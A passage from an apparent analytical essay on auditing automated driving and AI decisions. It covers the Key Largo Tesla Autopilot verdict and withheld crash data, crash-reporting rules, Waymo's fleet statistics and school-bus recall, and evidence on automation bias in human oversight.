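In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman explains that a Tesla sends some operating data to the company after a crash, such as whether Autopilot was on and whether the driver braked. A memory card behind the dashboard holds more data, sometimes going back to the day of purchase, but in a proprietary format that is very hard to decode. The card can also be lost when an insurer sells the wrecked car. Mike Nelson, a lawyer who works on such cases, has seen parts from a sold wreck end up all over North America.

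### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The impact pushed the SUV into a couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The Tesla's driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted. Autopilot's cruise control had limited the car to 45 mph, but the driver was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 mph. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV. It gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes, although they could work at up to 90 mph. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot aborted and displayed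 a visual alert, but the car did not indicate why Autopilot had aborted.

The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off automatic emergency braking. Autopilot had remained partly engaged, steering the car while the driver set the speed. A recorder that notes only "on" or "off" could not describe this state well or settle the dispute.

The driver accepted that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. Autopilot had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

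### The file that Tesla said it did not have

Tesla calls its package of detailed crash data a snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car's computer compresses the data and sends them to Tesla wirelessly. Tesla's servers unpack the files and index them by trip and by the identity of the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla can use these files to make an augmented video of what the car was detecting, processing and commanding.

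The plaintiffs, the dead woman's family and her boyfriend, began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the front camera and some diagnostic logs. It searched its servers for both identifiers, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and both sides inspected them that October. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the whole snapshot and found evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data from the beginning.

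*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui in the Washington Post, explains why the data could be recovered. Once Tesla's servers had confirmed receipt, the car automatically "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking removes a file's directory entry and frees the space for other data, but the contents remain until something overwrites them. A hacker known as greentheonly searched an exact copy of the computer's memory and found the key data within minutes. He had opposed Tesla's suggestion to switch on the original computer, because starting it could trigger updates that overwrite the evidence.

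The police had tried to get the data much earlier, in June 2019, when an investigator took both of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician there told him the data were corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence against it. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* quotes the investigator's testimony that a Tesla lawyer had told him a subpoena was unnecessary and dictated what to request. Electrek argues strongly against Tesla, but the quotations come from the trial transcript.

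### Mistake or concealment?

Tesla maintained that it had searched diligently and made a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer told the Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy". He also argued that Tesla had no motive to hide the file, because the video helped its case by showing that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had deliberately withheld the snapshot and tried to delete it. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla software engineer and manager testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. That testimony is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that it had the data all along, unless someone deleted the package but its unpacked files remained elsewhere on the servers. After the trial, Tesla said that the plaintiffs'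 experts had confirmed the relevant data were never deleted or corrupted.

Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla's initial failure to produce the data was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving the data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Electrek seems to have confused two cases. The October order quoted by CleanTechnica (2025) applies Florida state rules of procedure and concerns test documents, while the Key Largo case was in federal court.

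The result is worrying for auditors even if Tesla's account is true. The company had a system designed to index every snapshot, yet it told the plaintiffs for more than a year that this one did not exist. They could disprove this only because the police had kept the computers and an outsider knew how to read them. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access and he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

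### What the recovered data could settle

The video made from the snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, with a planned path running straight through the parked SUV. The plaintiffs also said that other log data, which Tesla produced late, showed the radar detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet.

A rough calculation, which comes from neither side, shows why the difference matters. At 62 mph (27.7 m/s), braking at a constant 7 m/s² stops a car in

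27.7² / (2 × 7) = 55 metres, or 180 feet.

If full braking had begun at 350 feet, the car would have stopped in time. From 170 feet it would have hit the SUV at about 15 mph, and from 116 feet at about 37 mph. Real brakes take time to build up force, so the actual impact speeds would have been slightly higher.

The logs therefore support the claim that the car had information it could have used. They do not establish that its emergency braking malfunctioned, and the plaintiffs' engineering expert never conclusively said that the braking should have activated. The car may have worked as Tesla designed it, with no braking for objects outside its lane. The logs cannot show whether that design was acceptable, which is a question for a jury.

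### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts as $19.5 million for the estate, $23.1 million for the boyfriend and $200 million in punitive damages. The driver had settled separately.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing in part that the dispute over the data had prejudiced the jury. According to Tesla, the judge had ruled this evidence irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs present it in closing as a sign that Tesla knew its system was defective. Tesla also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press that she thought the punitive damages were due to a cover-up. Koopman and Nelson, who followed the case from outside, instead emphasised Tesla's marketing,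 its weak monitoring of drivers and its decision to allow Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The verdict can't show how much the missing file influenced the jury.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the appeal in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The Chamber objected that the plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking three features that were not standard in 2019: a block on using Autopilot on such roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and braking for hazards outside the lane. It warned that such braking could cause false alarms, and that large awards will discourage safety technology. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also backed Tesla, asking the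 court to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory award if it does not overturn the verdict, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in its July update.

### When the data corrected the police

Vehicle data can also clear a manufacturer. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. Local authorities first reported that the driver-assistance system was engaged. According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, the NTSB's preliminary investigation found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100%, which disabled the system, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

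Tesla's head of AI had published the same explanation on X in June. The company could evidently read and release crash data quickly when it wanted to. Outsiders had no access to the data, so they could not check his claim until an independent agency examined the crash.

The pedal data do not show why the driver accelerated. He said he switched on Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, while changing the music, and then passed out. The woman's family has sued him and Tesla, and prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and NHTSA is also investigating.

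### What regulators receive and the public sees

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. An amendment in force since June 2025 gives them five days to report the most serious ones. The report is a form with facts such as the place, speed and injuries, plus a written narrative. NHTSA has to request the sensor data separately.

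NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two reports in which Tesla had all three redacted as confidential business information. Each covers a Model 3 that stopped in a live motorway lane in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit the cars from behind, and both drivers died. The reports list the cars' speed as zero and confirm that driver assistance was engaged.

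A reader can't tell from this why the cars stopped. The order covers any use of the system in the 30 seconds before a crash, so "engaged" does not prove that the software chose to stop. The driver might have braked, or the system might have stopped the car because he did not respond to warnings. The hidden narratives may explain why the cars stopped, or they may only describe the collision. Without the software version, nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can check whether the two cars ran the same release.

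Popa also reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. A vote on EU-wide approval was due in October.

Redaction limits what the public sees, but the regulator may also get an incomplete account. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

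Cruise employees had tried to show officials the full video the next day, but had internet problems and did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and errors of judgment, and found no proof of an intent to deceive. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA, then admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. If Cruise had been required to submit the full recording, officials would not have had to rely on an internet connection or on what employees told them.

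### Rules about what to record

California requires driverless cars on its public roads to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, in a form nobody can alter, and to keep it for three years. This data is much closer to what an investigator needs than the data from an event data recorder, but the rule does not cover driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot.

UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, covers only automated lane keeping systems. It requires a recorder that stores the time whenever the system starts, stops, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre, and whenever the driver overrides it. The recorder must also identify the software version, and its 2,500 entries are meant to cover about six months of use. It does not have to save images or detected objects. In 2024, UN working groups began drafting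 broader rules for automated driving.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act applies to a wider range of systems but is less specific. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The Act lists in detail what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Article 12 does not apply directly to cars and is not yet in force for lending. Even once it is, it will not expressly require a bank to store every input and the exact model version, both of which an auditor needs to rerun a decision.

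Developers might not fill this gap on their own. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 software projects that showed some concern for fairness, privacy, security or explanation, and found that developers did not log measures such as the fairness gap between groups.

The Act generally requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. This may be enough for routine monitoring, but the Key Largo plaintiffs first asked Tesla for the data four years after the crash.

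### Reasons for secrecy

Trade secrets and privacy are legitimate reasons to restrict access to crash logs, as they are for training data. Detailed logs can show where the software fails and where a driver went, and they can include footage of bystanders who never agreed to be filmed. Making the car's computer easy for outsiders to open might also make it easy for thieves and attackers.

De Laat proposes giving oversight bodies full access to training data and the public much less, and the same arrangement would suit crash logs. A regulator can read a crash narrative without publishing it, and a court can let victims see technical data while ordering the parties to keep it confidential. A plain description of what a car did on a public road does not necessarily reveal a trade secret. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has left the narratives readable in its public reports. A software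 version number reveals little about the code, but it would let researchers group crashes by release.

Secrecy also protects companies from lawsuits, and a manufacturer that holds the evidence in a case against it has a conflict of interest. Cars could reduce this problem by sending a hash of each crash file to the regulator when they send the file to the manufacturer. The hash would reveal nothing about the driver or the software, but the company could no longer claim that the file had never existed. According to Electrek, the Key Largo experts recovered such a hash from the car, along with the file's name and its location on Tesla's servers.

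## What can many miles and many crashes show that one crash cannot?

A fleet's crash and mileage totals can show whether the software crashes more or less often than people do, which even a complete log of one crash cannot. An auditor divides the fleet's crashes by its miles and compares the result with the rate for human drivers. She needs accurate counts of crashes and miles, but not access to the logs or the model.

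### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a fleet has driven m miles without a death, and its true rate is r deaths per mile. The chance of no death in one mile is 1 − r, so the chance of none in m miles is

(1 − r)^m ≈ e^(−rm).

The auditor looks for the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so rm = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/m.

A clean record would be even less likely at any higher rate, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/m.

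In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the target. Setting 3/m equal to that rate gives m = 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before release. Fleets have grown a lot since then, and Waymo (2026) reports more than 4 million driverless miles a week, enough to reach 275 million in about 16 months.

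The required mileage has hardly changed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2025, which requires 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles, but a single quarter does not reliably predict the rate for a whole year.

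A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. If its true death rate is half the human one, the expected number of deaths in 273 million miles is 1.5, and the chance of none is only 22%. After one death, the limit rises from 3/m to about 4.7/m, so the fleet needs about 431 million miles in total to pass. Proving a modest improvement takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, but argues that this and similar estimates rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The 3/m rule does not use that approximation.

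### Waymo's 271 million miles

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so an auditor can compare them much sooner. Waymo publishes the most extensive comparison for a driverless fleet, covering 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
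| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Waymo's mileage is close to the 273 million calculated above, but that figure applies only if there were no deaths, and it is based on a national average. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

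The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The choice of place matters a great deal, because the human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 90% below the human rate there but would be only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix.

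Waymo also adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be roughly 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks aren't corrected this way, which probably makes the human drivers look slightly better than they are.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. A parent deciding between a robotaxi and her own new car would want a stricter comparison. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars and human drivers. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Nobody has good mileage figures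 for sober, attentive drivers, so the same comparison can't be made with them yet.

Waymo's own researchers did the main analysis, using methods they have published in peer-reviewed journals. Outsiders can download the mileage and crash data and repeat the calculation, though both come from Waymo. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results also don't cover driving in snow, and the benchmark isn't adjusted for time of day.

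A large reduction in crashes in one city could be due to chance if the cars have driven few miles there. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it has driven relatively little. In an earlier analysis, Waymo calculated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over its Atlanta miles. That driver would have had a 30% chance of having none.

### When an update makes old miles less relevant

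Adding up miles assumes that the same software drove them all. An update can change the software in every car overnight, and Waymo's totals combine all its releases. The combined total can hide a fault in the current release, even though most of the miles are recent, as Waymo points out. Waymo also argues, correctly, that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for a reliable comparison.

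Drivers in Texas and elsewhere must stop for a school bus while children get on or off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that Waymo filled in, describes why its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped. Waymo's software had long included a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July, but according to the company this behaviour appeared only with the new release.

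That release was in wide use for about eight weeks, when the fleet was driving roughly 2 million miles a week. Even with no deaths, those 16 million miles alone could only show that the death rate was below 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate. They provide better evidence about injuries, because human drivers would have had about 60 injury crashes over the same distance. An auditor could therefore check each release for a large change in injuries, but has to rely on older versions for evidence about deaths, and how well that evidence applies depends on what changed between versions.

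Crash counts would not have revealed that Waymo's vehicles were driving past stopped school buses, because Waymo reported no collisions from it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 on the basis of one media report from Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because the fleet drove so many miles, the agency inferred that similar incidents had probably occurred. By 24 November, the Austin school district had documented 19, according to an email from the agency (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. Cities without such cameras may have had incidents that nobody recorded.

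Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and recalled the software in December, covering 3,067 vehicles. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but that the Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Koopman estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis and doesn't show the calculation. To settle which record is worse, someone would have to count how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many it passed.

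On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had stopped and prompted a remote employee to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove on. An update to the driving software could not have corrected that answer, so Waymos were passing school buses for more than one reason.

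### Nine crashes in poor visibility

Regulators can also find a possible defect by noticing what several crashes have in common. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four reported crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. On 18 March 2026, it raised the case to a more serious stage, covering 3.2 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then the case included nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency planned to examine six more incidents.

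Full Self-Driving relies on cameras, and a separate function is supposed to detect when their view is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency could judge each crash by whether the driver got a warning in time to react, without having to establish why a network missed a particular car in fog.

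Nine crashes alone don't give a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so there may have been more. In July, the agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode and the software version in each crash. Those figures would be enough to calculate an overall rate, but not a rate for driving in fog or glare. NHTSA can find a defect without a crash rate, since a system can crash less often than people do and still fail to give a warning that its driver depends on.

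Tesla began developing an update to the warning function on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. AP (2026) writes that Tesla told regulators three of the nine crashes "would not have occurred" with the update, which would still leave six. According to NHTSA's file, Tesla's own analysis found only that the update "may have affected" three. The agency did not know which cars had the update, and it was concerned that the updated function also failed to warn drivers properly.

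### Sixteen crashes in Texas

In May 2026, NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) opened an evaluation of Avride, which has about 200 automated cars, some of which carry passengers for Uber. The agency had watched videos of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Some cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, others had failed to slow for traffic ahead, and others had hit stationary objects. An employee sat behind the wheel in every case. The agency wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

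Avride answered that its incidents per mile had steadily declined, according to The Machine Record, an online register of such cases. In August the company recalled the software in 223 vehicles. It stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that under certain conditions the system may make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence", which describes the fault in more technical language but does not explain it.

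Avride says that three updates between January and March 2026 had already fixed the problem, and that it finished installing them on 27 April. It counts 21 incidents in the investigation, reported between December and April. A reader can't tell whether any of them happened after the fix without knowing the software version involved in each. The recall covers only sideways manoeuvres, but the agency had also listed failures to slow for stopped vehicles and to avoid objects.

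Investigations of this kind work well when a fault repeats and somebody records it. They are much less useful for a rare fault that first appears in a fatal crash, which investigators have to reconstruct from the car's own records.

### Is a better average enough?

Elon Musk argued for judging Autopilot by its average results when the system was under criticism. Issues in Science and Technology quotes his claim that universal use of Autopilot would have saved about half a million of the more than one million people who die on the world's roads each year. This figure assumes that a supervised system would halve deaths everywhere, including on roads it was not designed for. Waymo's results are a much better basis for the same argument. If a fleet prevents four out of five injury crashes, keeping it off the road until somebody can explain its every decision would allow many avoidable injuries.

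Defenders of this view can add that society already licenses human drivers by testing how they drive, without inspecting how their brains work. People who crash often don't know why they failed to see someone, and some give false accounts, as the Uber employee in Tempe did.

An article in Issues in Science and Technology rejects the comparison. After a plane crash, the public expects investigators to find out what went wrong so that it doesn't happen again, even though flying is safer than driving. The article also argues that technologies distribute risks and benefits unevenly, and that efficiency does not excuse an organisation from explaining its decisions.

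An average can hide how risk is distributed. Suppose a fleet prevents 100 injuries to people in cars but causes 10 additional injuries to children near schools. Total injuries fall by 90, but the children, who never chose to ride in the cars, are worse off. Waymo's published figures show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists, but they don't separate out children, so they can't show whether children face more risk. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, which suggests that the agency doesn't think a good overall record settles the question.

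A human driver who misunderstands the rule about school buses endangers people near one car. Waymo's August release put the same fault into its whole driverless fleet, and a successful repair can reach the whole fleet just as quickly. Explaining the software's mistake is therefore more valuable than explaining a human driver's, because the explanation can help prevent the same mistake in thousands of cars.

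The two sides conflict less than they appear to, because a good average is a strong reason to let a fleet operate, and regulators can demand explanations while it does. They conflict when someone proposes a restriction. According to Koopman, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. If human drivers had made those trips instead, Waymo's figures suggest that overall injuries would have increased. But a pause of a few hours a day would have given up only a small part of that benefit, and the company had already been wrong about the fix, so the district's request was reasonable even if Waymo's average is as good as it claims.

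### Arguments made before release

Fleet statistics become available only after people have taken the risk. A safety case is a structured argument, made before release, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For example, the claim that a car handles school buses safely might depend on the claims that it recognises the bus, stops, and stays stopped until the signals end. Simulations, track tests and earlier driving could each support a different claim.

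Waymo says it evaluates every candidate release against criteria set beforehand, and that an independent analysis assesses whether this process is appropriate. Its crash statistics then help check whether the process works. This kind of argument can also handle updates. If engineers change only the prediction software, they can keep the evidence for the brakes and repeat the tests that depend on prediction. This can fail when a change in one part makes an older feature misbehave, as happened in the August release, because a test can cover such an interaction only if someone has thought of it.

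*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher's mailing-list post, criticises Kalra and Paddock for treating a car as if its mileage were all anyone knew about it. Developers take many precautions before release, so it is more realistic to ask how much the miles add to the confidence people already had.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the evidence before release leaves a 10% chance that the software has twice the human death rate, and a 90% chance that it has one fifth of it. At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of driving 100 million miles without a death is e^(−2.2) = 11% for the dangerous version and e^(−0.22) = 80% for the safe one. After such a record, the probability that the software is dangerous falls to

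(0.1 × 0.11) / (0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.80) = 1.5%.

If the evidence before release had been so weak that the two versions were equally likely, the same miles would leave a 12% chance that the software is dangerous. A good safety case can therefore replace a lot of driving, but only if its starting probability is justified. The company that wants to release the software usually supplies that probability, so outsiders need access to the evidence behind it. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposed a national system for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles, but participation would be voluntary, so a company with a weak case could stay out.

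## Does a human in the loop make up for what cannot be audited?

When nobody can explain a learned model, the organisation using it often promises that a person will check its decisions. A human in the loop is a person who must approve, monitor or be able to override a system's decisions. Examples include a loan officer who approves each recommendation, a driver who watches the road while the car steers, a remote employee who responds when a driverless car signals for help, and a complaints officer who reviews a refusal on appeal. These jobs have different requirements, and an opaque system meets only some of them.

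| Role | Time | Information | Skill and authority | What an opaque system supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Minutes per case | The full file and grounds for doubting the recommendation | Ability to decide the case alone, and freedom to disagree | A score, usually without a reason |
| Monitoring with power to take over | Seconds | The road and the car's next move | Practised driving, constant attention, working controls | Often no sign that it has misjudged the scene |
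| Remote help on request | Seconds or minutes, if the car can wait safely | Current images and a clear question | Knowledge of local traffic law, and power to keep the car where it is | A request, but only if the software registers a difficulty |
| Reviewing on appeal | Days | The original inputs, the model version and the applicant's own evidence | Power to reverse the decision | Whatever records somebody kept |

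Opacity is least harmful on appeal, because a reviewer with a complete file can make a new decision on a loan application without knowing why the model rejected it. The harm is greatest for a driver supervising self-driving software, who has to predict the software's next mistake while the car is traveling at 60 mph.

### Do reviewers notice wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

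Dratsch and colleagues tested the first kind on radiologists, in an experiment that *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and attached a wrong AI suggestion to 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% otherwise. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

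The problem may not be specific to machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A bank creates the same obstacle if its staff must write a justification whenever they disagree with a system, but not when they agree.

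Other studies found weaker effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The researchers counted a switch to a wrong suggestion as automation bias, and the rate was 9% or less in both groups. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, while the other four all tested experts on work like their own. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive explains much of the bias, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task.

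According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A reader can easily check a highlighted sentence in a contract, but a loan officer can't easily check a default score from a list of the factors behind it, because the borrower hasn't yet repaid or defaulted. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, though it gives up most of the time the system was meant to save.

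### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual results so that different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If results follow a bell curve, this means the average person with AI beat about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). It outperformed both when people were better than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations often adopt a model on the grounds that it outperforms their staff.

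In *AutoAnalysis*, an update to the earlier work, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and code the studies, which gave 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and results varied a lot between experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across studies and may have other causes.

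For a bank, the 2024 figures are probably more relevant, because the update excludes simple predictive models. Neither analysis measures how often an official catches a model's mistake, but both are evidence against the assumption that adding a person to a good model improves the result.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors but wrongly overturns 4% of the correct decisions. She corrects 30 of the 50 errors but introduces 38 new ones among the 950 correct decisions, so the total rises from 50 errors to 58.

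This happens because there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one. If e is the model's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and w the share of correct decisions she overturns, review reduces errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w.

With the other figures unchanged, she would have to catch more than 76% of the errors or overturn fewer than 3.2% of the correct decisions, or the model would have to be wrong more than 6.25% of the time. If she caught errors only at the rate of the very experienced radiologists (45.5%), she would have to overturn no more than 2.4% of the correct decisions.

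Review is more worthwhile if the reviewer sees only doubtful cases. Suppose the 200 applicants closest to the cut-off include 30 of the 50 errors. At the same rates, she corrects 18 of them and wrongly overturns about 7 of the 170 correct decisions, which leaves 39 errors overall. She also has five times as long for each file. But she doesn't see errors in cases the model scores far from the cut-off, and an unrepaired pneumonia model could have scored asthmatics as clearly low-risk.

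A human reviewer helps more by finding new information than by rereading the data the model used. A loan officer who phones an applicant's employer may learn that the applicant's short time in the job followed a transfer within the company. The officer is less likely to notice that the model treats a group unfairly, because she sees one file at a time.

The errors may also differ in how much harm they do. In the original example, the reviewer removes 30 errors and adds 38, so review is still worthwhile if each removed error does at least 1.27 times as much harm as each added one.

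How often staff disagree with the model is a poor measure of how well they review its decisions. This reviewer overturned 68 decisions and made the results worse, while a perfect reviewer would have overturned 50.

### Does an oversight rule make a bad system acceptable?

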